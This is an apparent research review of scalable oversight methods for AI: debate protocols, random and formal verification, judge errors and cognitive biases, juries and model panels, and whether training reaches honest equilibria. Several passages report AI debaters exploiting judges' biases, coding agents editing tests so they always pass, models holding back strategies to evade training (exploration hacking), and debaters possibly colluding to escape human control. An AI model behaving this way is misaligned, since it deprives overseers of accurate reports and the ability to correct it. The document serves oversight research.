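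The other main example, a conference schedule, suits the method less well. A schedule has to meet 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once, and the organiser checks one at random in each round. If only one requirement is violated, each check has a 1% chance of selecting it. With an organiser who is right 90% of the time, the schedule must pass 332 checks to reduce the risk of accepting a flawed one to 5%. Going through the whole list twice takes 200 checks and would find the violation 99% of the time, provided the organiser doesn't repeat the same mistake. After 332 checks, the guaranteed minimum chance of accepting a sound schedule is below one in a trillion. The matrix test avoids this problem because at least half of the possible tests reveal a single wrong entry, while only one of the 100 schedule checks can reveal a single violation.

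The organiser may also ask questions to follow up suspicions, but those questions count toward the guarantee only if their chance of exposing a conflict is known. Zhang and colleagues therefore choose a fixed share of the checks at random.

Nobody has yet measured c or a with real people. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model questioned another, without prescribed checks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the verifier Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of the wrong initial answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 67% of the right ones. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones, so its approval was not evidence that an answer was correct. The theorems don't apply to these conversations, because the probability that such questioning exposes a false claim is unknown.

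### Sampling human judgements

Zhang and colleagues assume that the right answer doesn't depend on human judgement and that people can make mistakes when checking it. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) instead follow theorists of debate in treating human judgement as an oracle that defines the right answers. They ask when a single agent can prove the result of a long computation that consults this oracle.

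No method works for every such computation, a limit they credit to Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. A conclusion may depend on a million human judgements, and one wrong judgement would be enough to overturn it. Sumcheck can't replace Bob here because human judgement is a black box, with no formula to evaluate.

Chen, Kalai and Xi give proofs for two kinds of computation in which the judge doesn't need Bob. The first kind is *robust*, meaning its conclusion changes only if more than a certain share of the human answers change. Alice predicts all the answers, and the judge asks people a random sample of the questions. If a false conclusion requires at least 5% of her predictions to be wrong, the judge can find at least one wrong prediction with 95% probability by asking 59 questions, whether she made a thousand predictions or a billion.

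In the second, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, as in the previous section. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest a database, possibly the whole web, because anyone with the data can extend it to in-between points like the imaginary row 5 of the ledger. Nobody can ask people for their judgment at an in-between point, such as a question a third of the way between "Is this clause ambiguous?" and "Is this study flawed?"

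Checking a robust computation therefore doesn't require an honest opponent. But the method loses some flexibility. Li and colleagues point out that Chen, Kalai and Xi need the whole computation fixed at the start, whereas the debaters in their own protocol can split up claims as they go. The method still can't handle the 10,000-passage contract, because a random sample would probably miss a single bad passage. A follow-up, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026), is also restricted to robust computations.

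### Formal proofs and their specifications

A machine-checked formal proof is the limiting case of all these methods. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, so q is zero and one check is enough. The judge needs no random choices and asks no questions. Assuming the checker has no bugs, even an agent far beyond human ability can't get a false statement accepted. But the user still has to decide whether the formal statement matches the question they wanted answered.

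A program's *specification* is the formal statement of what it must do. For a program that sorts a list of names, the specification might be that the output is in alphabetical order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, since an empty list is never out of order, and an agent could correctly prove that it does. The specification also has to require that the output contains the same names as the input, each the same number of times.

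A check can also pass when the answer and the program used to check it contain the same mistake. *Function-Structured Reinforcement Learning with Executable Verifiers for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) includes a problem about how often nⁿ + 50 and n + 1 have no common factor. One solution treated an expression that alternates between 49 and 51 as if it were always 49, and arrived at 6/7 instead of 265/357. The accompanying program also produced 6/7, so the solution passed the test that the program and answer agree. The case n = 2 reveals the mistake, because 54 and 3 share the factor 3 but the faulty method finds no common factor.

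When the specification is right, a proof can reveal faults that testing misses. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) describes a learned program that correctly counted seven occurrences of something but couldn't report the result, because seven wasn't among its possible answers. The study found such faults with a formal verifier, but the computation required limited it to small sets of inputs. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) examined small learned components of language models that answer yes-or-no questions about people in a family. It proved that all 23 components that had learned the task never wrongly answer yes, however many statements they are given. It also rejected a component that had answered 3,000 random test cases correctly when allowed to run until it finished, because the component had to answer sooner inside the model. The proofs start from the component's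 input, so how accurately the model turns sentences into that input still has to be measured.

Both studies verified computations that could be examined. An opaque agent's computation can't be, but the agent can be required to prove claims about its output, such as a program or a plan.

The main attraction of stating safety constraints formally is that the same small program can check a proof however capable the agent that wrote it, even if no person could follow the proof. The constraints also don't have to describe everything people want. For example, a proof that payment software obeys the rule "No payment above $10,000 without a signature" covers every input, including those an attacker picks, even though the rule doesn't ensure that the payments are wise.

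The objection is that most of what people care about has no such statement. Li and colleagues give the example of an agent doing social-science research, which should not calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then build its paper around the most surprising one. Any researcher would agree, but few would think to write this into the task, and defining "misleading" in Lean would be harder still. An agent under pressure to satisfy the specification is also likely to exploit whatever the specification leaves out. Li and colleagues note that coding agents in slightly misconfigured training environments often edit the tests so that they always pass.

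A partial specification rules out some harms for certain but can leave gaps. The payment rule, for example, permits fifty payments of $9,999. A daily limit would close that gap, but the agent could then look for another. The same happened when Lyu and colleagues blocked the flaws in a learned judge one at a time. Partial constraints are most useful when the harm is easy to state and there are few ways to cause it.

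A specification can also include human judgement, such as "most expert reviewers would call this analysis honest". This condition can be part of a computation that consults the oracle, so the protocols for debate or robust computations apply, but the guarantee is only as good as the reviewers' answers.

Finally, an agent could translate an ordinary request into a formal specification. A person would then read a page of specification instead of a thousand pages of proof. Zhang and colleagues warn that checking a formal statement doesn't show that it matches the original claim. Lean can't settle whether the two match, because the original claim is in ordinary language. A mismatch may still be easy to recognise once somebody produces an example, as with the empty list. Finding that example takes an agent with a reason to look for it, such as Bob in a debate.

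## When the judge itself is wrong

Most guarantees for debate assume that the judge answers simple questions correctly. Entry 613 in the ledger showed that a liar who knows of one misreading by the judge can use it to win. Real judges make many mistakes, and the damage depends more on whether a liar can predict them than on how many there are.

### Random and systematic errors

Suppose the judge misreads 1% of the entries in the ledger. If the errors are *random*, every reading has a 1% chance of being wrong, so Bob gains nothing by steering the dispute toward particular entries, and a false total wins at most 1% of the time.

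If the errors are *systematic*, the judge misreads the same ten entries every time. A tester would have to check about 70 randomly drawn entries to have an even chance of finding a mistake. Bob can win every dispute by putting his surplus in one of the ten. He doesn't have to know the ten beforehand. If he tries a different entry each time, he will hit one within about 100 disputes on average and can then keep using it.

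Both judges are 99% accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't show which kind of error a judge makes. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts the same problem when AI agents do safety research, arguing that optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

### What repetition can repair

Repetition works well against random errors but doesn't help with systematic ones. If the judge reads the disputed entry three times and goes with the majority, the rate of random errors drops from 1% to 0.03%. But a judge that systematically misreads the 71 in entry 613 as a 77 will make the same mistake every time, and if the agents repeat the debate, Bob will lead the judge to the same entry.

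Adding judges helps if they misread different entries. Suppose three judges each independently misread 1% of entries, always in Bob's favour. In a ledger of 1,024 entries, the chance that at least two of them misread the same entry is about one in four. In a ledger of a million entries, a majority will misread around 300, and Bob needs only one. It would take nine judges to reduce the chance of a majority misreading even one of the million entries to about 1%. These figures are optimistic, because a badly written number is likely to mislead most readers in the same way.

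The protocol of Li and colleagues tolerates a few false steps in an argument, but not necessarily a judge who errs. It rejects a claim if Alice loses even one of 3,067 runs. With a 1% rate of random error, an honest Alice would almost certainly lose at least one. Putting each final question to five people and taking the majority answer would lower that risk to about 3%. If the errors are systematic, though, all five people give the same wrong answer and she still loses.

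A dishonest Alice has less freedom than Bob has in the ledger. When she claims that 66 of 99 papers support her, she needs at least 17 false answers. If the judge's errors are scattered, with about one in every group of 99 questions, they protect only one of those lies. Clustered errors help her much more. A five-round debate has 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, possible final questions, and errors on the right 17⁵, or about 1.4 million, would protect all her lies. That is 0.015% of the total, so even a very accurate judge could make all the errors she needs, for instance by being wrong throughout one unfamiliar subject.

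### Arguments that exploit people's biases

People make systematic errors, and a debater can provoke some of them. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 369 people and four detective stories. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The judges hadn't read the story and relied on the debaters' six speeches. The experimenters told the debaters to interpret the evidence as they liked but not to invent any.

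In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used a tactic aimed at a known bias. It organised its case around the first facts the judge had heard (anchoring), padded its speeches, used professional-sounding jargon or relied on a logical fallacy. The other side's speeches were the same as in a debate without tactics. The culprit's accuser and the innocent suspect's accuser used the tactics equally often, so the experimenters could separate the effect of the tactics from the effect of being right. Each person judged one debate.

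The tactics shifted verdicts towards the side using them by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2. That would raise an even chance of winning to about 59%. The estimates for the four tactics ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant individually. Of the 297 judges who saw a tactic, 59% sided with the debater who had used it, as did 62% of the 196 who also explained their verdict.

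Liu and colleagues had screened the debates with six language models. They kept a debate only if the tactic changed at least one model's verdict in the intended direction and none in the other. The result therefore applies to tactics already known to work on some judge. Such tactics are a reasonable stand-in for what a debater might learn by arguing repeatedly before a judge, but the experiment doesn't show that debaters would learn them, because the experimenters told the models to use them.

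The comparison with ordinary debates also depends on which speaker used a tactic, which the average doesn't show. The first speaker won 71% of debates without tactics, 67% when it used one itself and 50% when its opponent did. These figures suggest that tactics helped only the second speaker, but the 71% is imprecise because only 72 people judged debates without tactics.

Judges' accuracy varied much more between stories than between tactics. Of the judges who gave reasons, 72% were right about *Our Quarterback Is Missing*, 66% about *The Diamond Necklace*, 51% about *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* and 29% about *The Missing Briefcase*. Over all four stories, judges were right about 51% of the time with or without tactics, because the tactics helped the truth as often as the lie. Nobody judged the stories without a debate, so the experiment can't show whether debate improved on people's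 first impressions. The stories were also deliberately difficult, because the innocent suspect was the one earlier readers had most often thought guilty.

*The Diamond Necklace* shows how a judge can be wrong in a predictable way. High-heel marks in a carpet pointed to the thief, while an innocent colonel wore a baggy suit with large pockets. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases. Those who gave other reasons were right in only four of 16, and many of them reasoned that the colonel could easily have hidden the necklace. A debater can therefore accuse him without inventing anything, by repeatedly bringing up his pockets.

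Judges were bad at noticing the tactics. When a debater used one, 55% of judges reported biased behaviour, but so did 49% of those who saw a debate without any. Only 30% could say which side had used the tactic. Those judges chose that side less often than other judges did (48% against 63%) but were no more accurate, perhaps because distrusting a debater doesn't help when that debater is right.

Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. Speaking order may not be the cause, because it was fixed within each story and the culprit's accuser spoke first in the two stories that judges found easiest. The experiment had too few stories to separate the effect of speaking order from that of story difficulty.

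### People who start with the wrong belief

Judges may also be wrong before the debate begins. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues had people choose between two statements, read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and choose again. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. In the consultancy condition, people instead questioned a single copy, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others.

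The table gives the share of correct choices. The language models in it judged without any instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Condition | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 people | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| 80 people | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

After reading a debate, 19 people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and four switched the other way. After consultancy, where people heard from only one advocate, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one, yet people's average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

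The 19 switches against four are good evidence that debate corrected mistakes in this setting, but the evidence that it made people reliable is much weaker. The debate group began below 50%, and its final score of 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points, so it may have done no better than guessing. Its final nine-point lead over the consultancy group could also be due to chance.

The choice of topics limits the result further. In all ten, the true position is that the development exists. The honest debater on supersonic travel could point out that Concorde carried passengers, and the opponent had to explain away this well-known fact. A judge who concluded that these technologies are generally real would have scored well without weighing any arguments. The researchers wrote the statements, and no subject experts checked them.

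Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. This would fit the detective stories, where both sides drew on the same facts and the judges did no better than chance. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar caution about simpler oversight protocols. It reanalysed earlier work that had seemed to show they were effective, and concluded that the human evaluators had probably benefited from knowing things the models didn't. It adds that this advantage shrinks as models become more capable.

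The language models had less to gain, because most of the facts were probably in their training data. Of the three in the table, GPT-5.2 improved significantly and Gemma-3-4B became significantly worse, while Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold the false belief about a topic and then showed them the debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% correct to 20%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13% to 8%. The models had to answer from an assigned point of view but also abandon it if the debate gave them good enough reasons. Some of these results may therefore reflect how each model resolved the conflict between these two instructions rather than how well it judged.

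### Perfect debaters and a judge that sees four cells

When debate between people or language models fails, the cause may be the judge or debaters who argued badly. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* isolates the judge by using agents that need no training. It extends the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits to clothing and photographs, using six sets of images: an original and an altered version of each of the three kinds.

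The judge is a small neural network that classifies an image from four of its 36 cells. The agents see the whole image and find their best moves by searching through the possible replies. In consultancy, one agent names a class, such as the digit 7, and reveals the four cells that make the judge most confident in that class. In debate, the first agent reveals only two cells, and an opponent reveals the other two to make the judge doubt the class. The main measure is how often the first agent names the right class, since that is the answer a developer would use.

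The judge can be accurate when it sees only four cells of an image, if they are well chosen. On digits, it is right 60.6% of the time with random cells and 99.2% of the time with cells chosen to support the answer of a network that sees the full image.

In the first tests, the judge had learned only from random cells and did not change. The experimenters varied the consultant's strength by making it pick at random from a smaller or larger number of its top options. As the consultant became stronger, its answers became less accurate on all six sets, by 3.1 to 22.8 percentage points, because it found the rare combinations of cells that fooled the judge. In debate, where it faced an opponent, accuracy stayed roughly level, and at full strength debate was 4.8 to 22.9 points more accurate than consultancy.

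An opponent can therefore protect a judge from its own systematic errors, even when the agents exploit them perfectly. But debate never beat a much simpler method by more than 2.9 points. That method averages the judge's verdicts on all 58,905 possible choices of four cells and picks the class with the highest average. It works because no agent chooses the evidence, so the combinations that fool the judge are outnumbered. Averaging would be less useful for most disputes. As the experimenters point out, a judge can learn something about a picture from random cells, but random lines from a book seldom answer a question about it.

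In the second set of tests, the judge kept learning from the cells the agents chose and the correct answers, and debate lost its advantage. When the judge could see the class that the first agent named, consultancy and the best form of debate both gave about 94% correct answers on digits and about 76% on the altered clothing images. The judge mostly accepted the agent's claim. This did little harm because the judge had also learned to mark down the lies it could detect, so the agent had little reason to tell them.

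Accuracy was lower in longer debates. When the agents took turns choosing single cells, it fell to about 88% on digits, and the experimenters found no clear explanation.

These results suggest that some of debate's measured benefit comes from protecting a badly prepared judge, and would disappear with a well-prepared one. However, training the judge required known answers, which developers don't have for the disputes that matter most. The agents also showed evidence without making arguments. In theory, arguments help by reducing how much the judge must compute, as the subtotals do in the ledger example. A judge that looks at only four cells has no long computation to avoid, so the experiment provides little evidence about that benefit.

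### Juries of people

In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call for protection against debaters who exploit a judge's systematic errors. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper argues on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could help, unless its members share the same biases.

The detective stories show why shared errors matter. In that experiment, 72% of judges were right about *Our Quarterback Is Missing* and 29% about *The Missing Briefcase*. If 25 jurors with the same accuracy voted independently, the majority would be right 99% of the time on the first story and about 1% of the time on the second. Voting amplifies the majority view even when it is wrong, so a liar who can choose the subject of the dispute will prefer questions that most jurors get wrong.

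If most people answer a question correctly, the protocol can use this even without a jury by drawing the judge at random from a large pool after the debaters have settled on the point in dispute. Bob then can't tailor his lie to one person's blind spot. To him, one judge's systematic error becomes a random error, which repeating the draw corrects.

Carro and colleagues tested voting by grouping people who had read the same debate into threes. They formed the 72 groups afterwards from individual answers, so the groups never met. The majority's accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When votes counted in proportion to each person's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These were the best human results in the study, but the improvement over individuals is about what combining independent votes would produce. Individuals in the experiments that supplied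 the votes were right about 59% of the time after a debate, and three independent judges with that accuracy would reach 63% by majority.

Weighting votes by confidence helps only if confident people are more often right. Carro and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 61% among all judges to 74% among those who were at least 75% confident. But in the detective stories, the most confident judges were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to side with the debater using a tactic. Confidence seems to be informative on some questions and misleading on others, and a liar would choose the misleading ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists how to weight responses as an open problem in its research agenda.

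Discussion added nothing. When people talked for three to ten minutes before giving a final answer, accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

### Panels of models

Model judges are cheap enough to use in large numbers, but larger panels were not significantly more accurate in any arrangement that Carro and colleagues tried. Most of their panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some instructed to hold the true belief and some the false one. The accuracy of a simple vote by such a panel was 53.8% with three copies and 56.3% with seven, a difference that could be due to chance.

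When the copies discussed a question, they tended to conform. In three-member panels, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the rules required agreement, minority judges changed their answer 54% of the time. A lone correct judge adopted the wrong answer in 26% of cases, while a lone mistaken judge adopted the right one in only 18%. Requiring agreement lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

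Panels of different models did better. In groups of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The experimenters had also given these judges different personalities and backgrounds, so it's unclear whether the mix of models or of characters made the difference. They didn't test any kind of voting in mixed panels, although it was the most promising method for uniform ones.

Even different models may share more mistakes than different people do. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* lists shared weights, data and training processes as reasons AI outputs may be more correlated than human ones. The post version adds that debate has no good way to combine correlated evidence. Ten verdicts that all come from one mistake in the training data should count as one verdict, but a judge who sees only the verdicts cannot tell that they share a source.

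The experiments with juries and panels also measured average accuracy on statements that the researchers assigned to the debaters. Voudouris and colleagues consider the worst case more important, in which a dishonest debater searches for and picks a claim that the jury gets wrong. The agents in the image experiment could search for such a claim, but they faced a single judge.

### Designing around human error

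Another approach is to use a protocol designed for people who make mistakes. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, represents the human judge as a source H that may answer the same question differently on different occasions. A procedure M determines when to consult H, whether to present counterarguments and how to train the judges. This approach requires defending the assumption that M is safe when it relies on H, which is weaker than assuming that H is always right.

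M has access only to H's answers, so it has to query H often enough to compensate for the noise in them. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats robustness to systematic error as a further requirement on M, which more sampling can't satisfy. M must therefore be designed to meet this requirement, and experiments still have to show that a particular design does.

In the comments, Wei Dai asked how to choose ε, the rate of human error that the argument assumes. Researchers can measure people's errors on questions with known answers, but scalable oversight is meant for questions whose answers aren't known. A single rate also doesn't show whether the errors are random or systematic.

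*Can we trust the judge?* proposes building models of human bias into the adversarial training of debaters. It would also use signal detection theory to distinguish a judge's ability to tell true claims from false ones and the judge's readiness to accept any claim. This could help a developer decide whether to set a stricter threshold, for a judge who is merely too lenient, or provide better evidence, for one who can't tell the claims apart. The models would have to include the biases that a trained debater eventually finds, which may not be the ones psychologists have named.

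Liu and colleagues suggest borrowing from the courts by giving judges a checklist, so that they assess the evidence, the logic and the replies before reaching a verdict. They note that such measures have made different judges' decisions more consistent. This reduces random error, but judges can still share the same mistake. If the checklist leads every judge to ask who had the opportunity to take the necklace, they may all wrongly blame the colonel.

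## Whether a proven guarantee holds for trained networks

Even when the judge makes no mistakes, a false claim is sure to lose only if the honest side plays well. Nobody programs the agents to do so. Their strategies come from training, so a developer who relies on a protocol guarantee is relying on an argument like this:

1. Under the rules of the debate, optimal play is honest.
2. Training brings the agents close to optimal play.
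3. The trained agents are therefore honest, apart from occasional mistakes.

Theorems support the claim that optimal play is honest, given their assumptions about the judge and the argument. They also cover agents that fall only slightly short of optimal play. In the earlier example of prover-estimator debate, with five splits, ρ = 4 and a target of 95% correct answers, the proof by Brown-Cohen and colleagues requires each debater's reward to be within about 1/410,000 of its best possible reward, on a scale where the last round's stake is 1.

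The claim about training has much weaker support. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, UK AISI splits it into three parts. A pair of models that plays nearly optimally with realistic computing power must exist, training must settle, and it must settle at a *global equilibrium*, where neither debater could gain from any change to its own policy. Training works by small adjustments, so it may stop at a *local equilibrium*, where no small change helps but a large one would. For example, Bob might become very good at finding arithmetic slips but never learn to question a definition because his first clumsy attempts lose.

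A developer can see that the reward has stopped rising, but not which kind of equilibrium the debaters have reached. A commenter on UK AISI's post expected debaters to keep improving with more training. If so, the developer would also have to know how much improvement is enough. The DeepMind experiments on competition mathematics are some evidence that debate training moves in the right direction, but in them Bob learned to make false claims about Alice's solutions, unlike the honest attacker in a theorem.

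### Strategies that training never tries

Training can reward only what a model does, so a model that could make a winning argument but never does won't learn to make it. Its reward will level off as if it had nothing left to learn. UK AISI calls this *exploration hacking* when the model avoids a strategy to keep training from reinforcing it. For instance, Bob might hold back a type of counterargument that he doesn't want people to know about.

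UK AISI's argument therefore needs an *exploration guarantee*, which is evidence that the debaters aren't passing up large rewards. One proposal is to freeze Alice and train Bob further. If Alice's reward barely falls, she probably had few weaknesses for Bob to exploit. But her reward would also barely fall if Bob were holding back. UK AISI doesn't yet know how to get a robust guarantee, and strongly expects to need new methods for inspecting a network's internals. So although the theorems treat the agents as opaque, a developer may have to look inside them to show that the theorems apply.

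The commenter also objected that a complete solution would be almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. Suppose the debaters know a long password that the judge could check. Random attempts would never find it, so training would never reward a debater for revealing it. Guaranteeing that the debaters would reveal it anyway means guaranteeing that they will share any knowledge people can verify. UK AISI replies in effect that the problem is at least well defined, because a developer can ask whether a model is forgoing reward without first defining scheming. The objection is strongest for knowledge that is very hard to find by chance, and it matters less in the ledger dispute, where Bob only has to add up the entries.

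### An opponent that is also opaque

Bob is as opaque as Alice, and if he shares her blind spots, a test set can overstate how many of her errors he catches. Suppose Alice gives false answers to 10% of questions and Bob misses 20% of the errors in a test set. If he also misses 20% of Alice's errors, 2% of all answers will be false and unchallenged. But if both are copies of one model, Alice's errors are mostly ones the model doesn't recognise, so Bob might miss 80% of them, leaving 8% of all answers false and unchallenged. The transcripts wouldn't reveal this, because a debate in which Bob misses the flaw looks like a debate about a true claim.

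Cooperation is a different problem, in which Bob sees the flaw but says nothing. The debaters would need something to gain outside the game, because within it whatever Alice gains Bob loses. Another commenter on UK AISI's post suggested that agents who understood their situation might value escaping human control more than any reward in the debate. A third worried that the debaters might collude with the model that simulates the human judge. Training works against such a pact only if Bob sometimes breaks it, because he earns more when he does. UK AISI hopes to use a judge model too weak to scheme and to show this with capability tests, though it is unsure whether that will work once judges have to be more capable.

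In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob doesn't have to find the flaw, so ordinary software could replace him where his calculation is simple. The developer would then not have to trust a second network, but the judge and the rule for combining subclaims would still have to be right.

### What each kind of equilibrium asks of training

Honesty is a dominant strategy in that protocol, so Alice doesn't have to adapt to Bob, but training may penalize her very little for lying. Against a Bob who never picks a false subclaim, she wins as often by lying as by telling the truth. Even against a Bob who samples correctly, she may lose as rarely as once in 1,024 runs when she lies, if ρ is 4 and there are five rounds. If the developer trains on single runs, Alice's average reward may therefore be only 0.1% higher for honesty than for lying.

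The solution to prover-estimator debate is a Stackelberg equilibrium. During training, the estimates made by Bob, the estimator, may be out of date whenever Alice, the prover, changes her strategy. Until Bob catches up, Alice can earn rewards from errors in his old estimates, so her reward is a poor measure of her honesty.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that a developer can tell from Alice's average reward whether training has succeeded, since it falls below a known threshold if she can't support her answers. This works only if Bob is close to his best response, because a weak Bob also leaves Alice with a high reward. The differences in reward are also tiny. With ρ = 4 and five splits, an Alice who is always right can guarantee herself an average reward of 1/4,096, or about 0.00024, and a capable Bob can limit an Alice who is right 95% of the time to about 95% of that. If rewards varied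 between debates with a standard deviation of 0.1, it would take about 67 million debates to bring the standard error down to that difference.

### Learning without regret

In game theory, a player's *external regret* is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single strategy throughout, against the same moves by the opponent. If Alice won 600 of 1,000 debates and the best fixed strategy would have won 700, her regret is 100. When one player's gain is the other's loss and both learn in a way that shrinks their average regret to zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

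Debate has far too many strategies for the usual learning methods, whose computing time grows with the number of strategies N. If a statement consists of 1,000 binary choices, N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, therefore give each player an *optimisation oracle*, a subroutine that returns the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. An exact best reply isn't enough in general, because a player who always makes it is predictable. But if the oracle adds random noise to the score of each strategy before it picks the best, an existing method keeps the regret over T rounds to

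O(√(T ln N)).

The logarithm makes the number of rounds manageable. For N = 2¹⁰⁰⁰, ln N is about 693, so if we ignore the constant factor, average regret falls to 0.05 per round after about 277,000 rounds.

Training a network differs from this in two ways. First, the oracle searches every possible argument in a single step, whereas gradient descent makes local improvements and may miss the best reply. Second, the theorem concerns average play over the whole run. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, two players can keep switching moves and still play each a third of the time on average. To benefit from the theorem, a developer might have to deploy a randomly chosen snapshot from training instead of the final model.

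Chen and colleagues also ran a small experiment with GPT-3.5 on 100 reading-comprehension questions. They added noise to the probabilities that the judge reported to the debaters and made the debaters' wording more random. With both changes, the judge chose the right answer significantly more often (p = 0.045). This was one of three variants, and the result would not be significant after correcting for testing all three. They also didn't train the models, so the experiment provides little evidence about learning.

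A low external regret is less useful when the players' rewards don't cancel out. This happened in the DeepMind experiments, where Bob paid a penalty for long critiques that Alice did not receive. Such games call for a stricter measure, *swap regret*, which compares a player's results with what it would have earned by replacing each strategy it used with a better one. Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025), in *The Hidden Game Problem*, study games in which r of the N strategies always beat the rest, whatever the opponent does. Their method has a swap regret of

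O(√(T r³ log r)),

which doesn't depend on N at all. If r is 10, average regret falls to 0.05 after about 920,000 rounds, again ignoring constants. If r is 1,000, it takes almost three trillion.

The strategies that Buzaglo and colleagues have in mind are grammatical, relevant arguments rather than gibberish, but persuasive lies are also grammatical and relevant. Their method would quickly teach debaters to make such arguments, but whether debaters then learn to be honest depends on which of these arguments the judge rewards.

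### Learning from verdicts alone

These two papers assume that the debaters can find out which arguments would do best. Real debaters have to learn what convinces the judge one verdict at a time. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) treat this as *online learning*, in which a learner answers a series of questions and theorists count its mistakes. In each round, Alice answers a yes-or-no question and defends her answer against Bob, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know a set of rules that the judge might follow, but they don't know which one is right, and they never see the true answers.

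Lechner and colleagues show that Alice can win almost every round and still give wrong answers. In their example, the question is the same in every round, and Alice can offer a sound argument or an unsound one. The judge gives the right answer if she offers the sound one, whatever Bob replies, and adopts Bob's reply if she offers the unsound one. If Bob always agrees with her, there is a one-in-four chance that she starts with the wrong answer and the unsound argument, wins, and never has a reason to change. With Bob always agreeing, she averages at least 250 mistakes over 1,000 rounds but no more than 1.5 losses. If Bob always contradicts her instead, she averages no more than 1.5 mistakes.

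A Bob who always agrees is optimal by a worst-case standard, because a perfect Alice would beat him whatever he did. Lechner and colleagues therefore propose judging Bob by his regret, which leaves out the rounds he couldn't have won. The debaters' combined regret is then at least the number of mistakes, because whenever Alice gives a wrong answer, either she loses the round or Bob misses a chance to win it, and both count as regret. Ordinary training would also favour a Bob who contradicts her, if he tried it, because he would earn more.

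In another example, even debaters who minimise their worst-case regret can go on making mistakes. The judge reveals the answer to one question, Q, no matter what the debaters argue. The other questions are endless and all have the answer "no", but for each one Alice has to guess which of two arguments Bob can't refute. If every question is new, she can't avoid losing half the rounds on average. If she tosses a coin whenever Q comes up, she does no worse than this, so she still minimises her worst-case regret. But if Q comes up every round, she goes on being wrong half the time indefinitely. Two debaters who cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake.

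The example shows only that opposed debaters can meet the worst-case standard without learning. An Alice who remembers what the judge revealed also meets it, and she makes at most one mistake. The paper's description of learning as impossible for opposed debaters in such cases is therefore too strong.

Lechner and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean that Bob raises objections in good faith so that the two debaters reach the right answer together. They think training cooperating agents might be a promising direction. However, cooperating debaters are supposed to minimise wrong answers, and a developer can't reward them for this because nobody observes which answers are wrong. If the developer instead rewarded both debaters for a favourable verdict, they would share an interest in fooling the judge.

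### What a few wrong verdicts cost

Lechner and colleagues also examine what happens when up to k of the verdicts are wrong. They define a problem's *debate learning dimension*, d, as the smallest limit on mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee, without random choices, when every verdict is right. They prove that in some problems k wrong verdicts cause on the order of k × d mistakes.

The proof uses a problem with a single yes-or-no question. Suppose there are 100 pieces of evidence. If the true answer is "no", the judge always rules "no". If it is "yes", exactly one piece of evidence leads the judge to rule "yes", and the debaters don't know which. They can present two pieces per round, so they can try all 100 in 50 rounds. If they alternate between the two answers during those rounds, they make 25 mistakes, and d is 25.

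If the judge wrongly rules "no" when the debaters present the decisive piece of evidence, their search ends without a "yes", just as it would if the true answer were "no". To allow for k such errors, they have to try every piece of evidence k + 1 times. The proof shows that over 4kd rounds the debaters make about kd mistakes on average, whatever search strategy they use. With up to 100 wrong verdicts in 10,000 rounds, they make about 2,500 mistakes.

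In ordinary online learning, the learner hears the true answer after each round, except in the k rounds when it hears a wrong one. A good method then makes at most

k + O(√(kL) + L)

mistakes, where L, the *Littlestone dimension*, plays the same role as d. For a single yes-or-no question, L is 1. The table compares the two settings when 1% of the feedback is wrong, ignoring constant factors in the ordinary bound.

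| Rounds | Wrong feedback | Ordinary learning, upper bound | Learning from debate, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | about 111 (1.1%) | about 2,500 (25%) |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | about 10,100 (1.01%) | about 250,000 (25%) |

With ordinary feedback, the extra terms grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so the learner's error rate falls towards the 1% rate of wrong feedback. In debate, the error rate can stay at 25% however long training lasts, because each verdict shows only how one argument did, and a single wrong verdict can make a whole search fail.

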